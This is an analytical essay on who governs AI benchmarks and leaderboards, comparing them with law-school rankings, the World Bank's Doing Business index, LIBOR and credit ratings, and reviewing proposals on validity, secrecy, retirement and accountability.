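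*Governing the world at a distance* (Broome and Quirk, 2015) divides benchmarking into steps that also fit a coding benchmark. The makers reduce a programmer's work to the parts that a computer can grade. They then put unlike tasks on one scale, so that a repaired web form and a repaired mathematics library each count as one solved task. With enough use, people come to treat "coding ability" as a fixed quantity that the percentage score measures. The rank then adds a judgement that one model is better than another. Each step makes the result easier for a non-expert to use and hides a choice that an expert might dispute.

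Davis and colleagues treat the people who publish an influential indicator as part of governance, even if they have no legal authority. Officials like indicators because a decision based on a number is quick, consistent and easy to defend as impartial, which helps most when the public doesn't trust the official. Doubts about the data also tend to get lost within an organisation, because the staff who collected the figures know where the gaps are, but the person who makes the decision may see only the result. Davis and colleagues found a similar pattern in coverage of four country indicators in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Economist*. Reporters debated each indicator in its first year or two, but later mostly presented its scores as facts about a country.

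International organisations have a further reason to publish rankings. According to Kelley and Simmons (2020), in *Governance by Other Means*, states and campaigners resist international rules but more readily accept information and competition. A ranking provides both, and governments may then change their policies without being ordered to.

A well-known indicator doesn't necessarily change conduct. The United Nations' Human Development Index averages measures of health, education and income. Its creator, Mahbub ul Haq, wanted a single number with "the same level of vulgarity" as gross national product, and journalists used it as shorthand for how a country is doing. But Davis and colleagues found that its effect on policy was largely indirect. Frequent mentions of an AI benchmark are likewise weak evidence that people base decisions on it.

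### What law schools did

The sociologists Michael Sauder and Wendy Nelson Espeland interviewed 137 administrators and teachers at American law schools about the magazine *U.S. News & World Report*'s rankings of those schools. ABA Journal's *Law Deans Hate Rankings, but Help Perpetuate Them, Article Says* reports that most schools had adopted strategies to manipulate their rank, and that many were spending heavily in a kind of "arms race". Deans who disliked the rankings helped keep them important by competing in them.

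In a 2007 paper, Espeland and Sauder called this reactivity, meaning that people change their behaviour because someone is measuring it. They described two ways it happens. The first is a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a school that drops a few places attracts fewer strong applicants, its next class has lower test scores, and those scores push it down again. The second is that people start to see very different schools as better and worse versions of the same thing, so a school that trains lawyers for poor communities looks like a weak imitation of Yale. Some schools also gamed the formula by admitting applicants with low scores as part-time students, whom the magazine did not count at the time.

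Sauder and Lancaster's *Do Rankings Matter?* treated the rankings as a signal of quality and tested whether they affected admissions. It found that both applicants and schools responded to the rankings. This is stronger evidence than deans' complaints because it concerns what people did.

AI leaderboard rankings can also be self-fulfilling. Arena used to show high-scoring models to more voters, which gave their developers more data on what voters liked and so a better chance of keeping their high rankings.

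### The Doing Business index

The World Bank's Doing Business index ranked countries by how easy their laws made it to run a company, and by 2011 it covered 183 countries. The bank's staff asked local lawyers how many steps, how much time and how much money a hypothetical firm would need for tasks such as opening, hiring and firing workers, or enforcing a contract. Simeon Djankov, who led the project, said the index cost about $2 million a year, a small sum for an organisation of the bank's size.

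The method was based on a view of what good law is. Countries scored better for fast, cheap procedures, so rules that made it harder to dismiss a worker counted against them. The method also rested on the assumption that lawyers knew what small firms went through. The Peruvian economist Hernando de Soto, whose work inspired the index, had not trusted lawyers to know how hard it was to comply with the rules, so his team had simulated the process in Lima.

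The clearest evidence of the Doing Business index's power concerns aid, because some donors wrote the index into their rules. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US aid agency, required countries to score above the median on at least three of six measures of economic freedom, two of which used Doing Business data. A country that passed both of those measures needed to pass only one of the other four, while a country that failed both needed to pass three. If each country had an even chance of passing each of the other four, the first would have a 94% chance of meeting the requirement and the second a 31% chance. The difference would be smaller if those four measures tended to rise and fall together, as they probably did. The index mattered less in the World Bank's own aid decisions, where staff used five of the index's ten indicators to help score one of 16 criteria.

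There is also fairly good evidence that governments changed their laws. According to Davis and colleagues, even the index's critics seem to have agreed that it prompted many countries to reform. Georgia made its rank a priority around 2006, was named that year's top reformer, and bought newspaper advertisements about its success. The index was not the only cause, because USAID, the main US development agency, was pressing for the same reforms. Some of the reforms also met resistance. Large importers with a record of customs violations joined middle-ranking officials to block, at least for a time, a system that would have inspected only the riskiest shipments.

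Trade unions, the International Labour Organization and members of the US Congress also objected that the index's measure of employment law encouraged poor countries to weaken protections for workers. In 2009 the bank agreed to stop using that measure in its aid decisions, and the 2011 report gave it no weight.

A year before that concession, the bank's internal evaluators had criticised the project for having no systematic way to validate its information. In 2020 the bank suspended the index after finding irregularities in the data for its 2018 and 2020 editions. It ended the index in September 2021, when it published an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. The investigators found that the bank's leaders had pressured staff over China's rank in the 2018 edition, when the bank wanted China's support for a capital increase. China ranked 85th in a draft and 78th in the published edition.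 Kristalina Georgieva, formerly the bank's chief executive and by then head of the International Monetary Fund, disputed the findings.

The scandal discredited the index's data but not the idea that rankings have power, because senior officials would have had little reason to care about a difference of seven places if nobody used the ranking.

### Developers

A benchmark score can determine whether an AI researcher's paper is published. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States, eight in research, eight in product work and three in policy. The leader of an AI team told them that an academic paper that doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published. A research engineer called a very bad score a "hammer blow" because it could end a project. A PhD student complained that reviewers would probably reject a paper proposing a new benchmark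 because it presented no new method. Students therefore have more reason to compete on existing benchmarks than to build better ones.

Even a better test does not easily replace a popular one. New datasets are expensive to make, and Orr and Kang point out that dataset creators usually still have to position their work alongside the established benchmark.

In a 2024 history of AI research based on interviews and computational analysis, Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks narrowed the whole field. The shared tests that DARPA promoted in the late 1980s gave researchers clear goals and helped the field absorb new people quickly. But they also rewarded whatever raised the score, and researchers gradually concentrated on ever larger deep-learning models, the kind behind today's chatbots. Koch and Peterson think this hurt work on explaining models' decisions and reducing their energy use.

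It is hard to say how much of this concentration the benchmarks caused. Deep learning also spread because it worked and because faster chips and more data became available, and no AI field developed without benchmarks for comparison. The interviews do support part of the argument, that researchers will find it hard to publish ideas that initially lower the score.

The best evidence that rankings change what commercial developers build and submit is the version of Llama 4 that Meta customised for Arena's voters. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of their training budgets they spend on raising scores, so the common claim that benchmarks steer AI development as a whole is plausible but mostly unmeasured.

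### Buyers

All 19 people Hardy and colleagues interviewed used benchmarks to compare models, but those who worked on products or policy seldom treated a high score as enough to justify using a model. Low scores had more effect, since a poor result could rule a model out or lead its developers to look for a mistake. One software developer had never seen anyone launch or hold back a product because of a benchmark. A research scientist who built safety tests for a company said they got very nervous when colleagues called a model ready to launch based on a benchmark.

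Their main objection was that the tests did not resemble the work. A researcher in medical AI had found that scores on multiple-choice questions were a poor guide to performance in a clinic. An AI engineer described a legal benchmark on which every model scores between 70% and 80%. Those models might be too unreliable to use, but if people score 60%, the models might be better than people. A senior engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for following one person from week to week but of little use for judging which of two people is healthier.

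Several interviewees had built private tests for their own purposes. One company checked its models' output by hand because the improvements its customers cared about were too subtle for an automated test to detect.

Hardy and colleagues use a theory of how workers adopt new technology to explain why people keep using scores they don't trust. The theory names four influences on adoption: whether a tool seems useful, whether it is easy to use, whether other people expect its use, and whether the organisation and its equipment support it. The interviewees generally found public benchmarks easy to use and well supported, and felt that others expected their use, but those in product and policy work did not find them useful enough. A PhD student said researchers would turn to MMLU and similar tests "because everyone uses them", which is close to the definition of a de facto standard. A venture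 capitalist who invests in AI companies said that public benchmarking had become "like propaganda".

The study is small, and its participants may be more sceptical than most buyers. Hardy and colleagues found them through professional contacts, referrals and social media. Sixteen were men, and few had decided against using benchmarks. The product group consisted mostly of people who build or study AI systems, and none had a job title in purchasing. People may also be reluctant to tell a Stanford researcher that they picked a model from a leaderboard. The team labelled ten passages in the transcripts as describing a decision based directly on a benchmark, 14 as describing a decision influenced by one, and two as describing no influence. These are counts of passages, not people, but they suggest that participants based decisions directly on scores somewhat more often than the study's summary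 implies.

In the survey of technology chiefs that Ganhotra cites, outside scores were a routine part of choosing a model. This can be reconciled with the interviews if buyers use public scores to draw up a shortlist and then run their own tests. A public ranking would still have considerable power. If a company tests only the top three models on a leaderboard, the developer of the fifth loses the sale, even if its model would suit the company best and nobody there believes the leaderboard is accurate.

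No public study has followed a set of corporate purchases from the first list of models considered to the contract, so the effect of rankings on sales is still an assumption, although a reasonable one.

### Governments

Most of the AI rankings that governments have known longest compare countries rather than models. Erkkilä (2023), in *Global indicators and AI policy*, examined seven indexes that, according to their makers, could show how ready a country or city was for AI. Four were established indexes of competitiveness, innovation, talent and human capital, and the other three were new and had AI in their names.

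Two of the three new indices contained little or nothing specific to AI. Only three of the 42 indicators in the Government AI Readiness Index, from the consultancy Oxford Insights, were specific to AI: whether a country had an AI strategy, its number of AI start-ups worth over a billion dollars, and its number of AI research papers. An index of cities' readiness had no AI-specific indicators and relied on general measures of government, education and the economy, with Doing Business as one of its sources. The third, the Global AI Index from the media company Tortoise, did use AI-specific data, and took 72% of its 158 indicators from corporate sources such as LinkedIn and GitHub.

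Makers of new indexes borrow existing data because it is cheap, and they adopt older ideas about national goals along with it. Three of the four established indexes got 87% of their data from the same ten organisations, including 42% from the World Economic Forum. Erkkilä argues that the indexes therefore present AI policy as a race for talent, data and competitiveness, with little room for ethics or regulation. In 2020 Oxford Insights piloted a separate index of responsible AI use in 34 countries. The United States and Britain, which were near the top of the main ranking, did poorly on it. Oxford Insights left those results out of its main index, saying that many of the values involved were hard to measure.

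Erkkilä shows convincingly how the indexes frame AI, but does not test whether governments adopted that framing. There is some evidence that they didn't adopt all of it, since national AI strategies emphasize ethics as well as competitiveness, as Erkkilä acknowledges. A government that already wants to win an economic race may also cite a ranking to support a policy that the ranking did not cause.

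Governments' use of model scores is easier to document. US congressional committees cited CAISI's test results in a report on Chinese models, and CAISI has agreed to help federal agencies evaluate products. Neither example shows that a score changed a decision. When lawmakers have needed a firm threshold, they have so far preferred measures other than scores, mainly the amount of computing used to train a model. AI has no equivalent yet of the Millennium Challenge Corporation's rule, under which a country could lose eligibility for aid because of a published score.

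### The cases compared

The last column of the table gives the best-documented effect in each case, not the one the makers hope for or the critics fear.

| Ranking or test | Who makes it | Who pays | Who uses it | How it exerts pressure | Best-documented effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law-school rankings | *U.S. News & World Report* | The magazine | Applicants, law schools | Reputation, applications | Schools changed admissions and spending |
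| Doing Business | World Bank | World Bank | Aid donors, governments, investors | Aid rules, reputation | Countries changed business laws |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI | OpenAI, for 300 problems | Developers, the press | Reputation | Developers advertise their scores |
| SWE-bench Verified | Academic researchers and OpenAI | OpenAI, for the 2024 screening | Developers, buyers, CAISI | Research goals, sales | Developers competed for small leads |
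| Arena | Arena | AI developers, investors | Developers, the press | Reputation, sales | Meta customised a model for voters |
| Intelligence Index | Artificial Analysis | Subscribers and testing clients, including AI developers | Developers, corporate buyers | Sales, reputation | Developers put it in launch material |
| AILuminate | MLCommons | Sponsors | Developers, buyers | Sales, mentions in formal standards | Two ISO/IEC standards cite MLCommons' benchmarks as examples |
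| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | The institute | Companies, the press | Reputation | Some companies answer its survey |
| CAISI evaluations | US government | Taxpayers | Congress, federal agencies | Policy debate, purchasing | A congressional report cited them |
| EU AI Act benchmarks | Nobody yet | Nobody yet | European Commission | Legal reference | None yet |

In most of the AI cases, the documented effects are on what companies publish. The law-school and Doing Business rankings changed what institutions did, although researchers had many years to observe this. In several cases, the ranked parties also had some leverage over the ranker. AI developers are customers of Arena and Artificial Analysis, and the World Bank belongs to the states it ranked, including China.

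### Where AI benchmarks differ from rankings of states

The World Bank's Doing Business ranking lasted 18 years, whereas MMLU was saturated within five and DeepSWE spent four months in the Coding Agent Index. A short life limits the harm a bad benchmark can do, but it also leaves critics less time to challenge it. The unions that objected to Doing Business's measure of employment law had time to organise, find allies in Congress and get the measure changed. Critics of an AI benchmark often find that the industry has moved on by the time they have proved their point, and they have to start again with the next one. Researchers also struggle to show that a ranking changes behaviour, because they need to watch the same parties respond to the same measure over a long period, and few AI benchmarks stay in use long enough.

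AI developers can also raise their scores far more easily than states can. To improve its Doing Business ranking, a government usually had to change a law or procedure, which took time and met opposition. Some of those changes existed mainly on paper, but firms could at least rely on the new rules, whereas users gain nothing when a model memorises a test.

A third difference is who chooses which results to publish. The World Bank decided which countries to rank and published all of the results. AI developers select many of the scores in their own announcements, so a single unflattering test may do them little harm. Arena and the Intelligence Index are more like the World Bank, because their makers decide what to publish about models already on the market.

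AI benchmark scores are easier to check than the Doing Business rankings. Anyone repeating the Doing Business survey would have needed to find willing lawyers in 183 countries. Epoch AI ran o3 on FrontierMath and published a much lower score than OpenAI had announced. With held-out tests, though, only the few people who have the questions can check the scores.

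## Who is accountable for a benchmark

Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a board, that can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. Critics on the internet can embarrass a benchmark's makers but can't order them to correct a score. When a test is sealed, usually no rule requires the few people who can see it to report errors they find in its answers. Epoch AI voluntarily disclosed such errors after auditing FrontierMath.

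Several parties have a hand in a published score, and they owe explanations to different people.

| Party | What it should explain | To whom | Possible consequence today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test authors | Why the tasks measure the ability they name, and which errors they know of | Everyone who uses the test | Criticism, or rejection by a conference |
| Hosts of leaderboards and indexes | Ranking rules, changes to them, and income from ranked companies | Ranked developers and readers | Loss of trust and customers |
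| Funders | What they paid for and what access they got | Contributors and readers | Bad publicity |
| Developers who quote scores | Test settings, tuning, and results they left out | Buyers and investors | Bad publicity, or legal action over a deceptive claim |
| Agencies that rely on scores | Why the test suits the decision | Legislators, courts and bidders | Hearings, lawsuits or a reversed decision |

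Only developers and agencies answer to a body with legal power. A judge would ask whether a developer's claim was deceptive or an agency's decision was arbitrary, so a poor test might survive legal review if everyone reported it honestly. Holding anyone to account is even harder when one organisation has two roles. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and advertised its own score on it, and Arena ranks its own customers' models.

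Agencies can also be reluctant to explain how they test AI systems. When the General Services Administration announced its testing partnership with CAISI, a spokesman did not answer questions about its current practices, its scoring criteria or whether it would publish the results, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. The agency was also proposing contract terms that would let the government test suppliers' models for bias, truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chose, so a supplier that failed might not learn what the test had measured.

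### Tests that pass for standards

Companies and officials often make up for the missing forum by talking about tests as if they were standards. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that this gives the tests unearned authority. People trust formal standards partly because experts write them and affected groups have a say in the process. Other industries usually set a standard first and then test whether products meet it, whereas in AI the test comes first and people treat the score as if it were based on an agreed standard.

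In their view, this makes a test look neutral, expert and equally valid for everyone. It also makes a company that writes a test of child safety or election misinformation look like an authority on those subjects, even if no child-protection worker or election official took part. Abdu and Jacobs note that the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, although evaluations are central to its work. They also point out that the ARC Prize Foundation, whose reasoning test CAISI uses, calls benchmarks "both technical tools and diplomatic levers".

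The argument is right about procedure, since nobody sought general agreement from the affected parties before MMLU, SWE-bench Verified or FrontierMath became influential. AILuminate, with its open working group, is only a partial exception. The argument is weaker on effects, because Abdu and Jacobs rely mostly on what companies and agencies say about themselves and do not show that an official mistook a benchmark for a standard. EU lawmakers distinguished between the two when they reserved the presumption of compliance for harmonised standards.

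Dario Amodei's testimony to US senators also supports delaying regulation less than Abdu and Jacobs suggest. Amodei, of Anthropic, said the science of testing AI was far less developed than that of testing cars and aeroplanes, and asked for money to improve it. But in the passage Abdu and Jacobs quote, he wants the money so that "a testing and auditing regime is actually effective", which is compatible with wanting such a regime soon.

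They propose agreeing on what AI systems should do, together with experts in the relevant harms and the people affected, before writing tests. They don't expect this to remove the politics, since large companies have also used formal standards against smaller competitors, for example by making the standards so complex that compliance is expensive.

### The case for private standards

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, are more optimistic about industry's role. They want private bodies to govern AI through voluntary standards, written by consensus in a process open to companies, academics and civil society. They call this a "second-best" solution. An ideal regulator would be expert, fast, cheap and democratically accountable, but these qualities conflict, so they compare private standards mainly with government regulation as it exists. They argue that private bodies can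 draw on the people closest to the technology, respond quickly and work across borders, and that several standards can compete until users find out which works best. They acknowledge that companies may capture the process or ignore the result, but think careful design and government support can keep these problems manageable.

Mueller and Yoo distinguish standards written by an open body from de facto standards such as CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on its chips. Most AI benchmarks are closer to CUDA, so Mueller and Yoo's argument supports moving benchmarks into an open body rather than keeping them as they are. That position is close to Abdu and Jacobs's, but the two papers differ over AI companies. Mueller and Yoo see the companies' expertise mainly as an advantage, while Abdu and Jacobs see it as a source of undeserved authority.

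A formal standard can take three years, and by then an AI test is often obsolete, so the process is probably too slow for test questions. Consensus is better suited to procedures that change slowly, such as how to report uncertainty, disclose funding and handle complaints. An open body could set those rules and let test makers replace their questions as often as necessary. Developers now gain from choosing tests on which they score well, so a voluntary rule would probably need outside pressure, such as government buyers refusing to consider scores produced without following it.

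### How often tests meet basic requirements

*BetterBench*, a review by Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, shows how much test authors explain when nobody requires them to. It scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria drawn from research and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers. A benchmark earned 15 points for fully meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 for mentioning it and 0 for ignoring it. The reviewers considered an average of 10 reasonably good. GPQA averaged 11.0 and MMLU 5.5, the lowest of the 24, yet developers reported results on both without mentioning the difference in quality.

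The benchmarks averaged 10.7 for design but only 6.1 for implementation, which includes working code and protection against leaks. For 14 of the 24, the makers neither repeated their runs nor reported any measure of uncertainty. Only three came with an easy way to reproduce all the original results.

These criteria are minimum requirements, and each counts equally, so a benchmark's makers could raise its score by naming a contact person and adding comments to the code. Reuel and colleagues did not judge whether each test measures what its makers say it measures, which would have required specialists in every subject.

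Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, came closer to that question. Their 29 expert reviewers read 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Just over half the papers (53.4%) gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

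Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their tasks from data that was easy to get. Bean and colleagues show why this matters with AIME, the source of the test that developers highlighted most in 2025. Students take AIME without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A high score doesn't show that a model can handle larger numbers.

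The percentages are approximate because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a chance-corrected scale). Most conference benchmarks never appear in a launch announcement, so the review is better evidence about researchers' habits than about the famous tests. A test may be valid even if its authors never argued that it was, but without their reasoning there is little for critics to check or for the authors to defend.

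### Who is missing from test design

Test authors also decide whose knowledge and problems count. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites an analysis, co-written by Kraft, of 20 question-answering datasets. Several of the datasets had a disproportionate number of questions about men and Western places, and most of the popular ones came from elite Western institutions.

An average score can hide a model's poor performance on questions about some regions. Suppose 900 of a test's 1,000 questions concern Europe and North America, and 100 concern the rest of the world. Model A answers 95% of the first group and 45% of the second correctly, while model B gets 90% of both. Both score 90% overall, so that score gives a buyer in Nairobi no reason to prefer B. Translating a benchmark doesn't solve the problem, because a Swahili version of MMLU would still contain law questions that assume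 US law. Official bodies are only somewhat more representative. Kenya is the only African member of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has no members from Latin America or South Asia.

Branford and Kraft apply the philosopher Iris Marion Young's idea of structural injustice to benchmarks. Structural injustice is harm that results from many ordinary decisions without anyone intending it. A laboratory reports results on a popular test because others expect it to, a smaller one can't afford to compete, and the people who write and label the questions often have low and unstable pay. A forum that looked only for misconduct would find none. Branford and Kraft call some of these harms oppression, a description that depends on accepting Young's broad definition. They also don't separate the effect of benchmarks from that of computing costs, which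 would favour rich laboratories even without benchmarks.

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) tested whether language models steered homebuyers towards different places according to race. NFHA and 17 other organisations reported in their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that existing benchmarks had not been designed to detect such discrimination. Staff who read the raw answers also found invented facts and faulty prompts that automated scoring had missed.

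The letter asks for tests of two kinds of discrimination. One is different treatment, which a tester can detect by sending the same request and changing only the buyer's race. The other is unequal results, where an apparently neutral system leaves one group worse off. Such tests are expensive and have to be adapted to each country. A test built around US civil rights law, for example, would need different categories in India or France. The expense and extra work seem reasonable for testing software that recommends homes or screens job applicants, but would be harder to justify for testing how well a system solves physics problems.

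### NIST's guidance and blind tests

NFHA was commenting on NIST AI 800-2, the draft guide that CAISI published in January 2026. The guide covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. In July, the International Network used the draft as a basis for its own guidance. The network tells evaluators to write down what each benchmark claims to measure and to inspect the questions where they can. It also warns that automated grading can push evaluators towards testing abilities that a machine can score easily.

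Guidance like this could correct vague claims and missing error bars with little effort. Other improvements would take more work. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argued that accuracy alone hides how unreliable an AI agent is. Suppose two agents each average 70% on 100 tasks. One solves the same 70 tasks every time, while the other has a 70% chance of solving each task. If each agent attempts every task five times, the first will solve 70 tasks on all five attempts and the second only about 17 (0.7⁵ = 0.168). A company could keep the first agent away from the 30 tasks it fails, but it couldn't predict the second agent's failures.

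The researchers tested 14 leading models and found that accuracy had risen steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while reliability had barely improved. They used a limited set of benchmarks and call the findings preliminary. Their method also needs five runs per task, which takes about five times as much computing, but this is worthwhile for an agent that can issue refunds or delete files.

The guide's main weakness is that it is voluntary, so NIST can't use it to require the discrimination tests that NFHA wants in areas such as housing. According to NIST, CAISI also did not plan to publish the comments it received, so outsiders may never learn which objections it rejected or why.

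NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026) offers a method for organisations that want to design their own assessments. It starts from the organisation's goals, so its results should be more relevant than a public ranking. But each organisation would need staff who can design a sound test, and its results would be hard to compare with anyone else's.

AITE, NIST's blind-testing programme, deals with contamination and some conflicts of interest, because NIST runs the tests and sells no AI models. Organisations with unpublished data can contribute their own tasks (NIST, 2026). The programme started with three tests and results for a single model. NIST plans to expand it in four phases to hundreds of tasks and to publish measures of uncertainty beside the scores (NIST, 2026). NIST cautioned against reading too much into early results from so few datasets,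 according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

Because participation is voluntary, a developer that expects a poor result can opt out. NIST would also need independent specialists to check the sealed answers. The programme depends on public money and staff, and it tests models first come, first served, as capacity allows. If the queue grows long, some results will arrive after developers have replaced the models.

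### Retiring a test

Most benchmarks have no rule for when to stop using them. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) lists seven grounds for retirement: saturation, contamination, unbalanced data, too many wrong answers, an obsolete task, assumptions that no longer hold, and changes in what words or labels mean. Under its proposal, a benchmark's makers or an outside body would assess the benchmark, publish a report and notify users. The report would give the reasons, a timetable, any replacement and advice on how to interpret old scores. If only some questions were faulty, the assessors could withdraw just those.

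Government agencies or industry panels could also keep lists of retired tests, which would help when a test's makers have abandoned it. Developers could appeal, and independent experts would sit on a review board. San Joaquin and colleagues suggest that the EU's AI Office start with tests of dangerous abilities and set a deadline for companies to update their model cards, which would be a new duty under the AI Act.

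The end of SWE-bench Verified shows what such rules could add. OpenAI acted on its own authority, rival developers had nowhere to appeal, and no independent board examined the replacement it recommended. But a formal process would have been slower and would have invited lobbying, since companies would want to keep the tests they do well on and retire the others. San Joaquin and colleagues leave this problem partly open because they set no thresholds. For example, they cite MMLU's error rate without saying what rate is too high.

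### Audit trails and secret questions

Appeals and reviews need evidence, which an audit trail can provide. An audit trail records what someone would need to reconstruct a score, including the version of the test, the prompts, the settings, every answer and grade, and any changes along the way. The Princeton researchers showed its value on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, by finding a problem that the final scores alone would not have revealed. They had a language model check full transcripts against a list of rules and found that the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

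Records don't guarantee that anyone can repeat the test. NFHA points out that the developer of the model that grades the answers may withdraw it. Storing transcripts is cheap, but publishing them exposes the questions, which may then end up in future models' training data.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, propose keeping questions secret while they are in use and publishing the procedures. Outsiders would know who governs the test, what qualifications the question writers have, and how the makers check for contamination and saturation. The proposal comes with a simple model in which a benchmark score s is

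s = q + ξ + ε/B

where q is the AI system's true quality, ξ is bias from causes such as contamination, ε is random noise and B is the benchmark's validity. If validity halves, the noise in the score doubles. Validity changes from one period to the next according to

Bₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)Bₜ + A

where δ is the share of validity lost in each period and A is the amount restored by new questions and better oversight. With B at 100, δ at 0.3 and A at 30, validity stays at 100. If publishing the questions raises δ to 0.5, validity falls to 80 in the next period and eventually settles at 60. Publishing the procedures raises A, because it makes the test's makers more accountable.

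Esposito and Zhang build these effects into their model, so the model clarifies their argument but doesn't prove it. It also doesn't account for outsiders finding errors in public questions, as they did in SWE-bench Pro. A secret test therefore needs independent reviewers who can see the questions, and its makers should publish the questions once they retire them.

Scale AI developed DualChem, a chemistry test, with CAISI (since renamed CAISSI). A Scale AI executive told FedScoop that holding back the data was the key to trusting the results. But Scale AI also sells data to AI developers, and keeping the test secret doesn't help outsiders see how the company separates that business from its work on government tests.

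Somebody also has to pay for new questions and reviewers. Suppose an extra round of checks costs $100,000 and helps the test's users make decisions worth $400,000 more. If the test's maker can recover only a fifth of that benefit, or $80,000, it will skip the checks. This is a good argument for public funding. Esposito and Zhang also argue that hard questions will keep getting more expensive because few experts can write them. They use pay data from micro1, a company that recruits professionals to train and evaluate AI. The pay premium there was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. The data come from one company with an interest in showing that such experts are scarce, and they don't measure how fast costs will rise.

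### LIBOR and credit ratings

Financial regulators have already had to decide what duties the makers of an influential benchmark have to the people who rely on it. LIBOR was an interest rate that determined payments on loans and other contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Each day, a panel of large banks estimated what it would cost them to borrow, and an administrator averaged the middle estimates. Some banks distorted their estimates to profit from trades or to look healthier during the 2008 financial crisis. In 2012 American and British authorities fined Barclays about $450 million, and fines for other banks followed. Britain began regulating LIBOR in 2013, and the EU adopted a general law on financial benchmarks in 2016.

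Developers who report their own test scores are like the banks that submitted rates for LIBOR, since both can gain from the numbers they supply. Arena and Artificial Analysis are more like credit-rating agencies, which also charge the companies they rate. Before 2008, those agencies gave top ratings to mortgage investments that later collapsed. In response, the US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required annual inspections of the agencies and rules to keep sales considerations out of ratings.

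| Duty in finance | Equivalent for an AI benchmark | Would it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the method and consult on major changes | Announce new tests or weights early, and show old and new rankings together | Yes |
| Disclose and control conflicts of interest | Publish income from ranked developers, and keep sales staff away from ranking rules | Yes |
| Hold contributors to a code of conduct | Have developers certify the model and settings behind a self-reported score | Yes |
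| Keep records for inspection | Store answers, grades and changes, with secret questions under seal | Yes |
| Plan for the benchmark's end | Name a replacement and explain how to read old scores | Yes, on a much shorter timetable |
| Publish how past ratings turned out | Compare scores with results in real use | Partly |
| Get official authorisation | License test makers | Only where a law relies on the test |

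Past credit ratings are easier to check than benchmark scores because a borrower eventually repays or defaults. No comparable outcome shows whether a score for an AI model's "reasoning ability" was right, though a benchmark's host could ask buyers how well highly ranked models had worked for them. Regulators also moved markets from LIBOR to rates calculated from actual transactions, but AI developers can't do the same because no record of transactions shows how capable a model is.

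Liability for errors in financial benchmarks would also be difficult to extend to AI benchmarks. An error of 0.01 percentage points in the interest rate on a $1 billion loan costs the borrower or the lender $100,000 a year. A company that bought the wrong model after a two-point scoring error would struggle to show how much it had lost, or that the score had caused the loss. Penalties for deception are more practical, since an investigator can determine whether a developer tested one model and released another.

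Licensing every test maker would do more harm than good. Students and academics created MMLU and SWE-bench, and they could not have afforded a bank's compliance staff. Since January 2026, the EU's rules on financial benchmarks have mostly covered only those classed as critical or significant. AI rules could likewise require little of a research paper and much more of a test that determines government contracts or legal duties.

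Dodd-Frank also told federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their regulations, because those references had given private companies too much power and discouraged investors from judging for themselves. The European Commission would risk creating the same dependence if it named a private benchmark under Article 51 of the AI Act. Before doing so, it should at least require the test's owner to disclose its conflicts of interest, keep records and let independent experts inspect the questions.
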